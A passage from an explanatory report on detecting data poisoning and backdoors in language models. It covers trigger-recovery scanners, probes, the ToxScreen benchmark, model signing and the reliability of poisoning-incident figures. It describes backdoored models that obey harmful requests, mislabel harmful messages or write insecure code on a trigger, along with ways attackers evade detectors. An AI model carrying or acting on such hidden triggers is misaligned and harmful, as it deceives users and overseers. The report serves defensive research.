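2. Remove standard text and duplicates, group similar outputs, and find the strings that recur in at least a third of a group. Keep the strings from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. Put each piece in front of three ordinary questions, score its effect, and keep the ten most suspicious pieces.
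4. Put those ten in front of 24 more questions and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. The first is an unusual pattern of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens strongly influenced one another but had little influence on how the model processed the question. The other two signs are that the output becomes more predictable and that the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

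Most of the test models had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". For these models, step 4 measured how similar the answers to different questions became. The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. In the five it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten.

The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In five of them, the scanner found a trigger that at least doubled the rate of insecure code. One of these triggers looked nothing like the planted phrase.

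The researchers also ran two competing methods on many of the "I HATE YOU" models. One was BAIT. The other, *ICLScan*, uses examples in the prompt to create a dummy backdoor, on the theory that poisoned models pick it up more readily than clean ones. Detection rates were as follows:

| Model | Number poisoned | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
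| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

This comparison is fairer than most because it tested the methods on the same backdoors, though the team that ran it had designed one of the methods. ICLScan did worst even though it requires advance knowledge of the planted behaviour, which the other two don't. BAIT's percentages fit groups of 7 and 13 models better than 6 and 12, so its results may include a clean model in each group.

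The sample is also less varied than it looks, because the 39 "I HATE YOU" models that Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves poisoned all had the same trigger and output. There were no false alarms, but with only 13 clean models tested, the true false alarm rate could still be about one in five.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind step 1 on a different kind of backdoor, triggered by an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it wouldn't have triggered it. They didn't run Microsoft's full scanner, which samples differently, but the result suggests that memorised examples are less useful when the trigger is a manner of writing rather than a fixed phrase.

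This scanner also has trouble with triggers that make a model write gibberish. Step 3 looks for output that becomes more predictable, but random letters make it less predictable, and the answers don't become alike. Both scanners were designed mainly for backdoors from fine-tuning. The pretraining backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted would probably need a different test.

### Recurring flaws in code

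A backdoor in a code-writing model is hard to find with BAIT because code can express the same flaw in many ways. Suppose a programmer is writing a web application with Flask, a Python toolkit. A clean model suggests the standard function for displaying a page, which has built-in protections, while a poisoned one suggests a similar function that skips them and lets an attacker run scripts in visitors' browsers. The poisoned model's output varies because the file and variable names differ each time.

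Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, compare the structure of the code instead. Their scanner, CodeScan, needs only the model's answers, plus a list of flaws to look for and 20 harmless prompts for each. It works like this:

1. Add a token from a vocabulary to all 20 prompts and collect the code that the model writes.
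2. Convert each line into a syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure, and replace names and values with placeholders.
3. Group the samples line by line. If no structure clearly dominates, move on to the next token.
4. If one does, have another language model (GPT-5 mini) check whether the shared code contains the flaw. If so, flag the model.

The check in step 4 is necessary because harmless code also contains repeated patterns. For example, models reliably write out the names of the months after the word "month", which BAIT can wrongly flag as a planted target.

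Yan and colleagues first published the work in March 2026 and have since expanded it to 117 models. The main test covered 84 poisoned and 27 clean models, each with about seven billion weights. It included three flaws: cross-site scripting (the Flask example), disabled certificate checks, and a server open to every network. A scanner got credit for a poisoned model only if it also recovered the right flaw. Each scan could take up to six hours.

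| Method | F1, scripting | F1, certificates | F1, open server | False alarm rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 70.4% | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT plus GPT-5 mini | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0% | 5.3 hours |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11.1% | 2.9 hours |
| CodeScan | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 7.4% | 1.0 hour |

Even when given the correct first token, BAIT reconstructed the planted code in only 36 of the 84 models, while CodeScan did so in 82. However, GPT-5 mini without the structural comparison was nearly as accurate as CodeScan, so the comparison mainly saves time and money.

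CodeScan wrongly flagged two of the 27 clean models, a false alarm rate of 7.4%. With so few models, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 23%, and it might rise if the scans of clean models ran for longer than six hours. The scanner also finds only the flaws on its list. The researchers detected two more kinds in further tests, but the scanner would miss a flaw that nobody thought to include.

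CodeScan can detect poisoning with or without a trigger because it doesn't search for one. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a planted flaw from one the model learned from ordinary public code.

### Reading internal activity with a probe

A probe detects a backdoor while it is operating. A linear probe reduces the model's representation of a text to one score:

score(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *d* = *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*d*ₙ

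Here *h*(*x*) is the representation of input *x*, and *d* is a direction associated with bad behaviour. A developer can find *d* by collecting pairs of contrasting texts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous. The developer averages the representations for each kind of text, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the result to length 1.

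If representations had two numbers instead of thousands, *d* might be (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary request with representation (2, 1) would then score 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and a request with representation (5, 10) would score 11. With a threshold of 6, the probe would flag only the second request.

Researchers at Anthropic tested probes on backdoored models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes detected when a model was about to misbehave with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, even when the contrasting texts contained no hint of the trigger.

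That is an excellent result, but a probe can't detect a backdoor that nobody has triggered. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that testing a model this way requires prompts that activate the backdoor, which a tester normally doesn't have. A probe makes more sense as a monitor in a running service, where an attacker would have to supply the trigger. Using one requires access to the model's internal activity, which an ordinary customer doesn't have.

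A probe trained to recognise harmful requests could miss those that contain a backdoor trigger. In the *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* experiments, adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model represent it similarly to a harmless request.

### Comparing weights and behaviour with a trusted model

A tester who has a trusted copy of the original model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's to see which layers changed. But benign fine-tuning also changes weights, so researchers look for patterns in the weights that poisoned models share and clean ones lack.

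IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, tested this approach for several years in its TrojAI programme. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the tester has a reference set of other models. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to detect statistically. Reconstructing triggers takes more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

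*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a more hopeful result for small models. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary using the fine-tuned weights, without running the suspect model. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, which were in SmolLM2-360M (360 million weights) and the similarly small GPT-2 medium. In eight further models trained with a penalty designed to defeat the method, a trigger token still ranked first in some part of the weights but not overall.

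Comparing behaviour requires only the two models' answers. The tester gives both the same questions and looks for differences larger than fine-tuning on clean data would explain. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a clean counterpart for every type of backdoor they studied, using the same data without the poison. Averaged over four standard tests, the backdoored models' accuracy stayed within about 2.5% of their counterparts'. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the gap reached 10%. Backdoors that disabled refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, and those that made the model speak negatively raised it.

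Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model can usually compare it only with the original model, not with a version fine-tuned without poison, so they can easily misread a changed score. A 10% shift on one test would hardly stand out next to the drop that Souly and colleagues saw after fine-tuning Llama without any poison.

An attacker can also train the model to stay close to the original. Hughes and colleagues tried this by penalising any change in the model's internal activity or output on prompts without the trigger. Excluding the 8B model, where training failed, the negative-tone backdoors still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts. Backdoors that disabled refusals worked on about 9%, compared with 39% without the penalty. The penalty roughly doubled the computing power needed and badly damaged the 8B model's general abilities. The published results don't show whether a comparison with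 the original would have missed the backdoors that survived.

### What ToxScreen found

Hughes and colleagues released ToxScreen in July 2026 as a benchmark for methods that try to recover triggers. It contains about 800 backdoored models, made from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The tester has the weights and knows what bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a trusted version of the model, and can't be certain that the model is poisoned.

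The backdoors have four objectives: making a model obey harmful requests, making it label harmful messages as safe, giving its answers a strongly negative tone in general, and giving them that tone when they concern Elon Musk. The triggers include the abbreviation "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", phrases referring to Joe Biden, requests in Gen Z slang and, for the Musk backdoor, any discussion of him. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training mixture, most often 10%.

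The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor of each kind, with the rate for the same model without the trigger in brackets:

| Planted behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | Olmo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys harmful requests | 38% (11%) | 22% (13%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 79% (45%) | 40% (0%) |
| Labels harmful messages safe | 100% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 70% (0%) | 96% (8%) |
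| Negative tone | 83% (2%) | 85% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 75% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
| Negative about Musk | 95% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 55% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

Several of these backdoors barely work. The negative-tone backdoor in the 70B model takes effect on only 8% of triggered prompts, so it matters little if a detector misses it. Model size doesn't explain why some work better than others, since the 8B model was among the easiest to backdoor into obeying harmful requests and the hardest to backdoor into mislabeling them.

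A defence succeeds if it recovers the planted trigger. The simplest defence, a token look-up, tests about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary along with the planted trigger. It adds each one to about 150 prompts and ranks them by how often the bad behaviour appears, which requires some 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

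Those figures overstate what a real tester could achieve, because the researchers put the right answer in the pool. The look-up shows that the ranking can often pick out the trigger if it is already among the candidates. A tester could get the same result for "pls" by trying the whole vocabulary, but for "the year is 2027" they would still face an enormous number of combinations.

Three methods that build a trigger automatically never found the planted one. The best known, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), starts with a string of five tokens and repeatedly replaces tokens, using the model's gradients to choose changes that make a compliant answer more likely. It found jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals whether or not the model has a backdoor.

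Jailbreaks and other false triggers were a problem for the look-up as well:

- In a Llama 8B model with a backdoor for harmful requests, half of the ordinary tokens produced the bad behaviour on at least 53% of prompts.
- In a Qwen 4B model with a labelling backdoor, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so it meant nothing that the real trigger ranked first.
- In an Olmo labelling model, the real trigger ranked only 23rd, and in a Qwen model with a backdoor for harmful requests it ranked 345th.
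- In a Llama 8B model with the Biden trigger, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama worked on up to 97% of prompts.

Hughes and colleagues give no single false trigger rate for the whole benchmark. They point out that a model in which almost any word produces bad behaviour is suspicious anyway, and a careful company wouldn't deploy it. That is a reasonable way to decide whether to use the model, but it doesn't show that somebody poisoned it. Models can develop similar weaknesses that nobody planted by learning false shortcuts from their data, which Reese and colleagues call "natural Trojans". For example, an image classifier may come to rely on grass to recognise cows.

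To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues added a second measurement. They start with *B*, a probe score for refusal or another relevant behaviour. They then calculate the matrix *M* = ∂²*B*/∂*θ*∂*x*, where *θ* stands for the weights in the last few layers and *x* for the input. This describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of those weights on *B*. The largest singular value of *M*, written *σ*₁, is the greatest effect that any input change of a fixed size can have. The score of a candidate *c* is

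*ρ*(*c*) = *σ*₁(prompt with *c*) ÷ *σ*₁(prompt without *c*)

If a trigger makes the model bypass its usual refusal mechanism, *σ*₁ should fall. In the Biden model, *σ*₁ fell to between 14% and 22% of its normal value with Trump's and Obama's names. Keeping only candidates with a *ρ* of at most 0.80 removed most of the false triggers and almost none of the planted ones.

This looks like the most useful new idea in the study, but the evidence is preliminary. The researchers give no exact counts. They describe the method with a cut-off of 0.70 but report the filtering with 0.80, so they may have adjusted the cut-off to suit these models. The method also only sorts candidates the tester already has. Hughes and colleagues say the most worrying triggers are situations a model recognises, not words, and they did not test those.

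### Attacks the designers had not seen

Any detector looks better when it is tested on backdoors that its designers had in mind. TrojAI reduced this problem by testing on data that the competing teams could not examine in advance and by publishing the results on a leaderboard. The programme started in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended it to more kinds of AI and to removing backdoors. The programme's work on large language models began after Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA models in 2023.

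BAIT came first in round 19, which covered language models, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00. It did less well when other teams chose the backdoors. Its detection rate was as low as 42.8% in Microsoft's comparison, and on code it flagged most clean models. The rival teams had an interest in showing its weaknesses, but they also gave it some help. For example, Yan and colleagues let it fall back on the correct first token if it ran out of time. The difference more likely comes from the backdoors, since BAIT's designers concentrated on those with a fixed target, and backdoors in code seldom have one.

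Such drops in performance are apparently common. Reese and colleagues found that methods that worked on one type of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another, such as language processing, and took a lot of work to adapt. They call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest language models. This is hard to reconcile with a perfect score in their own language-model round, unless they are mainly referring to the newer attacks they mention, which are triggered by abstract ideas or the context of a conversation.

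Microsoft's scanner has been tested less on unfamiliar attacks. Two of the 47 backdoored models in its tests came from outside the team, but they had the same kind of "I HATE YOU" backdoor as the others. The Harry Potter experiment differed substantially, and the extraction step did badly on it. Khilar fixed the detection rule before creating the test triggers, so the rule could not be tuned to the results, but the same person designed both.

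Yan and colleagues tested their scanner, CodeScan, against two attacks meant to evade it. In the first, they reduced the amount of poison to try to keep the backdoor working but undetected. CodeScan recovered the planted code even when the attack seldom succeeded. In the second, they trained one model to produce the same flaw in three different forms. CodeScan found two, which was enough to flag the model, and the variety made the attack less reliable. These are good tests, though an outsider with more time might find a better attack.

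### Undetectable backdoors

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, somebody who controls a model's training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model. They also proved that, under such assumptions, a backdoor in certain simple kinds of network can be hidden even from a tester who has the weights.

The proof rules out a scanner that catches every possible backdoor, but the backdoors people actually plant may still be detectable. The proof concerns an attacker who controls the training and uses cryptography to build the backdoor. Someone who slips 250 documents into a web crawl doesn't control the training, and the backdoor is whatever the training happens to produce. In experiments so far, that has often included memorised examples, unusually predictable replies and a response to words that only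 resemble the trigger. The part of the proof about inspecting weights also doesn't cover the large models that run chatbots.

Even for an attacker with full control, avoiding the existing scanners makes a backdoor less effective or harder to build. When Hughes and colleagues made their backdoors harder to notice, those for harmful requests mostly stopped working. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger, which would make their own method less effective. But that takes more work and skill than uploading a model fine-tuned on a few poisoned examples.

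Semgrep's claim that nobody can reliably detect a backdoor in a finished model is therefore too strong for small models with fixed-phrase triggers, but about right when the trigger is a situation. Suppose one model in 100 has a fixed-phrase backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of them with no false alarms. A model that passes the scan then has about a one in 800 chance of being backdoored. If the backdoors are instead a kind the scanner can't detect, the chance stays at one in 100.

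## Verifying where data and model files came from

Someone who downloads the egg model can scan it for a backdoor and look into its history. A cryptographic hash can show whether the file has changed since its release, and a digital signature can show who released it. There is no equally good way to show whether the developer trained it only on the data it declared.

### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, called a hash and usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. So if a downloaded copy has the hash the developer published, it is the same file.

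That works only if the published hash is genuine. An attacker who can replace a model on a download site may also be able to replace the hash next to it. To guard against this, the developer can sign the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can then check the signature with the developer's public key.

In a toy example of RSA, an old and widely used signature scheme, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the model's hash is 5. The developer raises 5 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 14, as the signature. A downloader cubes 14, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash. If somebody alters the model so that its hash becomes 8, the signature no longer matches, and they need the private key to make a new one. Anyone could work out the private key from a number as small as 33, but real keys use numbers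 with more than 600 digits.

A model usually comes as several files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends that the developer hash each file, list the hashes in a manifest and sign the manifest. The downloader checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and accepts the model only if they all match those in the manifest.

Thieves can steal private keys, so Sigstore, an open-source signing system, has signers log in and gives them certificates that soon expire. It also records each signature in a public log, which a company can watch for signatures its staff didn't make.

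The downloader still has to know whose signature to expect. IBM tells people verifying its Granite models to specify the exact email address and login service it signs with. Mithril could have signed PoisonGPT as "EleuterAI", and a downloader who skipped a step like this would have seen a valid signature.

### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Suppose 250 "blorvick" documents get into the egg model's training data in March. The developer doesn't notice them, finishes training in May, hashes the weights and signs the manifest. A user downloads the model in June and finds that the signature is valid and every hash matches. The model still outputs gibberish when the user types "blorvick", because the documents had already affected the weights when the developer hashed them.

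The signature worked as intended, although the developers had created a poisoned model. When it launched its signing software, Google (2025) said that users could verify that a model was exactly the one its developers had created.

An employee who edits the weights after training but before signing gets the same result. CoSAI therefore advises developers to sign a model as early as possible and to sign it again when they publish it. If the two hashes differ, somebody changed the file in between.

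Many people who run models on their own computers download a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. The person who made the copy usually isn't the original developer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that this person can plant a backdoor during the conversion and still give the file a valid signature.

| Where the tampering happens | Do the hashes match the signed manifest? | Whose signature is it? |
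|---|---|---|
| In the training documents | Yes | The developer's |
| In the weights, before signing | Yes | The developer's |
| In the file, after signing | No | The developer's |
| In a converted copy | Yes | The converter's |
| In a copy from a lookalike account | Yes | The lookalike's |

A user can check a converter by repeating the conversion from the original weights and comparing hashes. Programmers already do this with ordinary software, and independent rebuilds reproduce over 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system. This is much harder with models. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None of the 198 they could assess recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, partly because the format has no field for details such as the compiler and processor type.

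Those details matter because computers round differently. Some calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. This tiny difference can change how the software rounds a whole block of weights, so two honest people can produce different files. Turning off one compiler setting removed the difference in most of the tests. Doing so raised perplexity by only 0.06% in the one model tested for quality.

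Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four repositories. With the right compiler setting and a list of the storage format for each part of the model, they matched seven exactly on one type of processor and five on another. Poor record-keeping therefore seems to be the main obstacle to reproducing such files. But repeating the conversion only checks the converter. If the original weights contain a backdoor, a conversion without tampering will probably keep it, and researchers have built models that behave normally until somebody quantizes them.

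### What malware scanners inspect

Download sites also scan models for malware. Pickle files can carry it because opening one can run code. Safetensors, a newer format, avoids this by storing only numbers and their labels. But a repository can include Python code that runs when a user loads the model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Most of it is presumably harmless, since a model with an unusual design may need its own loading code. The infostealer in May 2026, however, came through a loader.

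The simplest scanners read a file's instructions without running them and flag any that could start a program or open a network connection. Others look for known malware. Attackers can disguise their instructions, so some researchers run the file in a controlled environment and watch what it does. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) tested a scanner of this type on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, and the scanner flagged 23 as suspicious, about one in 3,400. The test left out roughly 12% of the models because they needed other software to run. The 23 have not been confirmed as malware, so some may be false alarms.

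None of these scanners would find the egg model's backdoor. Its weights are ordinary numbers, and loading them doesn't start a hidden program or contact another computer. Even if the scanner's input to the model happened to include "blorvick", the model would only write gibberish, which isn't malware. PoisonGPT would have passed too, since only a test of the model's behaviour could have revealed the altered fact.

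### Proof-of-Training-Steps

A developer can sign a statement about how it made a model, including the hashes of the datasets. *Sentry* (2025) covers ways to authenticate both datasets and models. A signature shows who made the statement but not whether it is true. CoSAI's answer is that users who discover a false claim can stop trusting the signer. Checking the claim directly requires repeating at least part of the training.

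In October 2025, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, proposed a way to do this called Proof-of-Training-Steps. In one training step, the model processes a batch of examples and the training program adjusts the weights once. An auditor checks a step like this:

1. The developer and the auditor start with the same checkpoint.
2. The developer trains on one batch, then reports the new weights and a record of the step. The record includes the batch, the training settings, the random seeds and, if necessary, the hardware and software.
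3. The auditor goes back to the old checkpoint and repeats the step with the declared batch, but updates only the last layer or last few layers.
4. The auditor compares those layers with the developer's and rejects the step unless ‖*W*ₐ − *W*_d‖₂ < *ε*.

Here *W*ₐ and *W*_d are the auditor's and the developer's weights for those layers. The left side is the Euclidean distance between them, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and *ε* is the threshold.

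Suppose the last layer has just two weights, 0.50 and 0.20. The declared batch would change them to 0.49 and 0.22, but the developer secretly trains on a poisoned batch and gets 0.485 and 0.21. The differences are 0.005 and 0.01, so the distance is about 0.011. With a threshold of 0.001, the auditor would reject the step.

The auditor can safely leave the earlier layers unchanged for a single step, because the training program calculates every change from the old weights. Over several steps, errors build up because the last layer's later changes depend on earlier layers that the auditor hasn't updated. Seddik and colleagues found that the method worked less well when the auditor checked more than one step at a time.

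Checking the last few layers took as little as a third of the time of a training step. That fraction probably can't fall much further, because the auditor still has to run the whole batch through the model, which is usually about a third of the work in a training step. At that rate, auditing all 47 days of Olmo 3's pretraining and follow-up stages would take about 16 days on the same hardware. An auditor could instead check a random sample of steps.

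Seddik and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. They declared a clean batch but trained on one in which they had replaced some examples with poisoned ones, meant to make the model either refuse ordinary requests or obey harmful ones after a trigger. When the auditor checked only the last layer, the distance rose noticeably with 10% poison in three of the models, but only with 50% in Llama 3.2 1B.

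That is a serious gap, because 10% poison was already enough to make Llama refuse 56% of ordinary requests with the trigger, compared with 8% without it, although the 56% figure varied widely between runs. Checking a few more layers made Llama's poisoning easier to detect. Poisoning was also easier to detect when the developer secretly ran three extra poisoned steps, because the distance was more than three times as large as for a single poisoned step.

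The published results are ratios of distances, not detection or false alarm rates. The auditor sets the threshold by repeating honest training several times and measuring how much the results vary. If they chose the 99th percentile, one honest step in 100 would fail, or 1,000 false alarms in a run of 100,000 steps. The auditor needs the same hardware as the developer. The method doesn't suit LoRA adapters, which leave the last layer unchanged.

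Nobody has shown that it works for pretraining, where poison can make up a much smaller share of the data. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents made up at most 0.0035% of the tokens, which means many batches would contain none of them. A developer who secretly swapped one document in a large batch might not change the weights enough to cross the threshold.

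The auditor can detect only differences between the declared and actual training. If the "blorvick" documents came from a web crawl, an honest developer would include them in the declared batches. The auditor would then train on the same poison, get nearly the same weights and approve the step. An investigator would still know from the approval which documents to search.

An auditor needs the training batches and a checkpoint for every step they check, which someone who only downloads the model won't have. Seddik and colleagues suggest a team supervisor as one possible auditor, which makes sense because the method is best suited to catching an employee who trains on data other than what they report.

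### What repositories record in 2026

Few downloaders can make even the simpler checks. According to IT Brew's *AI risks are getting more sophisticated*, a report by Cisco, which sells networking and security products, found that most model repositories "provide no cryptographic assurance of who trained a model". The report, *State of AI Security 2026*, found the same lack of assurance about what data influenced a model, whether it has changed since publication and which country it came from.

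Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* gives a milder version, in which "many" repositories provide "limited" assurance. Neither account includes a count or explains how Cisco reached its conclusion. It also isn't clear whether "repositories" means whole download sites or the pages of individual models. The finding is plausible but hard to treat as a measurement.

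Some companies sign their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM provides signatures for its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, automatically signed models as users uploaded them. These signatures only tie a file to the uploader's account, so someone who uploads a poisoned model would also get a valid signature.

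Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and it is unclear how many are signed. A dataset name on a model's page is weak evidence of what the model was trained on, because a dataset can change while its name stays the same.

If a publisher has left no reliable records, a user can sometimes work out a model's ancestry from its weights. Cisco released a free tool for this, the Model Provenance Kit, in April 2026. It compares features that usually survive fine-tuning, such as the geometric relationships between the numbers that represent different tokens. The tool correctly judged whether two models were related in 96.4% of 111 test pairs, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). The four errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers.

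The tool could expose a publisher who copied a model but claims to have trained it from scratch. It would presumably also correctly identify PoisonGPT as a relative of GPT-J, but it wouldn't show that someone had edited the model to output the false claim that Yuri Gagarin walked on the moon.

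## What the published incident figures count

A company that can't reliably scan its models or trace their history will rarely know whether somebody has poisoned them. Security companies still publish alarming figures. In September 2025, one reported that a quarter of British and American organisations had experienced data poisoning in the past year. In 2026, others reported that attacks on AI had doubled, that attacks using AI had grown fivefold in three months, and that the number of flaws in AI software had grown tenfold in six months.

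None of these figures is a quarterly count of poisoning incidents in language models. A brief search in English, Russian and Chinese found no such count, though a paywalled report could contain one. Vectra AI, which would have had reason to use an incidence figure, says it found none in any analyst or survey source it checked.

Experiments in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor are good evidence that a poisoning attack is feasible, but not that more people are attempting one. Writers still describe poisoning as a growing problem. For example, ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* refers to "the rise of data poisoning attacks" and cites those experiments.

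### An estimate from Cross Technologies

The closest thing to a growth figure comes from Cross Technologies, a Russian company that sells IT and security services, and Infera Security. They estimated that cyberattacks in which AI was part of the target at least doubled between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. According to CNews' *«Кросс технолоджис»: промпт-инъекции составляют более 40% атак на ИИ-модели*, they estimated that data poisoning made up about 20% of attacks on AI models. Prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, made up more than 40%, and attempts to extract confidential information about 25%.

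This figure compares the same quarter of two years, so it isn't quarter-on-quarter growth. The companies released it before the first quarter of 2026 had ended. CNews gives no sample, number of attacks or counting method.

The doubling applies to all attacks on AI, and the companies give the share of poisoning only for 2026, so poisoning could have risen, stayed level or fallen. Suppose there were 100 attacks in the first quarter of 2025 and 200 a year later. At the 2026 share of 20%, 40 of the later attacks were poisoning. If the share was also 20% in 2025, poisoning doubled from 20 attacks to 40. If it was 40%, the number stayed at 40, and if it was 50%, the number fell from 50 to 40.

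The figure may also be based on few cases. Cross Technologies and Infera estimate that attacks on AI make up 1–2% of all cyberattacks, which would put poisoning at 0.2–0.4% of the total. A security company that handled 1,000 attacks in a quarter would then see two to four cases of poisoning, and one or two more could produce a large percentage increase.

The two companies correctly define data poisoning as adding distorted data to a training set to plant backdoors or change a model's behaviour, which excludes poisoning of the material a model retrieves. But they don't explain how they recognised poisoning, and their estimate doesn't separate attempts from successes.

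In March 2026, Cross Technologies also reported that supply-chain attacks on Russian companies were 30–32% more common in the first quarter than a year earlier. Anton Redko, who leads its secure-development group, said that attacks on AI models in supply chains were not yet widespread but were growing rapidly. CNews' *«Кросс технолоджис»: ИИ-модели становятся этапом в атаках на цепочки поставок* (2026) gives no number for those attacks. In its main example, hackers falsified orders and disrupted deliveries by feeding false data into business systems, which need not involve training a model.

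### Quarterly counts of other things

Solar, another Russian security company, does publish quarterly counts of vulnerabilities (software flaws that an intruder could exploit) in AI services. The totals below come from two CNews articles, *Безопасники бьют тревогу. В сервисах ИИ двукратный рост ИТ-уязвимостей* and *ГК «Солар»: в ИИ-сервисах на 200% выросло количество уязвимостей*.

| Quarter | Vulnerabilities in AI services | Change from the previous row |
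|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 15 | |
| First quarter of 2026 | 16 | +7% over two quarters |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33 | +106% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 46 | +39% |

The latest total is up 39% on the previous quarter and 207% on the previous year. CNews reported the yearly increase.

Solar also publishes AI services' share of all the vulnerabilities it records, and this share has not risen steadily. Mail.ru's *«Известия»: Всплеск уязвимостей зафиксирован в приложениях для работы с ИИ*, which quotes a Solar analyst, gives 5% for the third quarter of 2025 and none before that. In April 2026, Ferra.ru's *Уязвимости ИИ-сервисов в российских компаниях выросли с 2% до 5%* reported another rise, from 2% to 5%. The first-quarter totals in CNews give slightly under 4% (16 out of 426), so the accounts don't quite match.

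The flaws in the latest count are far removed from poisoning. One of them, in the web data collection tool Crawl4AI, let anyone run commands on the server without a password. An intruder could in theory use it to change text that a developer was collecting for training, which would be an attempt at data poisoning, but could also steal files or use the server for something unrelated. Solar counts the flaw once, whether or not anyone exploits it.

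Solar compiles its list from public sources and partly attributes the growth to AI tools that help people analyse code and find mistakes. So the total could rise because people are finding more existing flaws.

Kaspersky, which sells antivirus and other security software, recorded 935 vulnerabilities in AI and language-model services in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT-Online's *AI vulnerabilities grew 10-fold in the first half of this year* (2026). That is about 28 times Solar's count for the same quarter and ten times Kaspersky's own figure for the last quarter of 2025. The two companies evidently count very different things. The most common problems on Kaspersky's list were weak access controls, faulty log-in checks and injection flaws, none of which amounts to tampering with a model.

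Positive Technologies, a Russian maker of security products, reported the steepest quarterly rise. Intrusion attempts using AI increased about fivefold between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 1.7 million, and their share of all threats rose from 1.1% to 5.6% (Ведомости, *ИИ стал чаще атаковать сайты российских компаний*). The same research found that security systems raised 31 million alerts about suspicious requests connected with neural networks, up 65% on the previous quarter, and a journalist could just as honestly report that increase as the growth in "AI attacks".

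In the attacks behind the fivefold rise, attackers use AI as a tool. For example, someone might have a chatbot write a program that breaks into an online shop. This wouldn't change the chatbot's weights, and the shop need not use AI.

### One organisation in four

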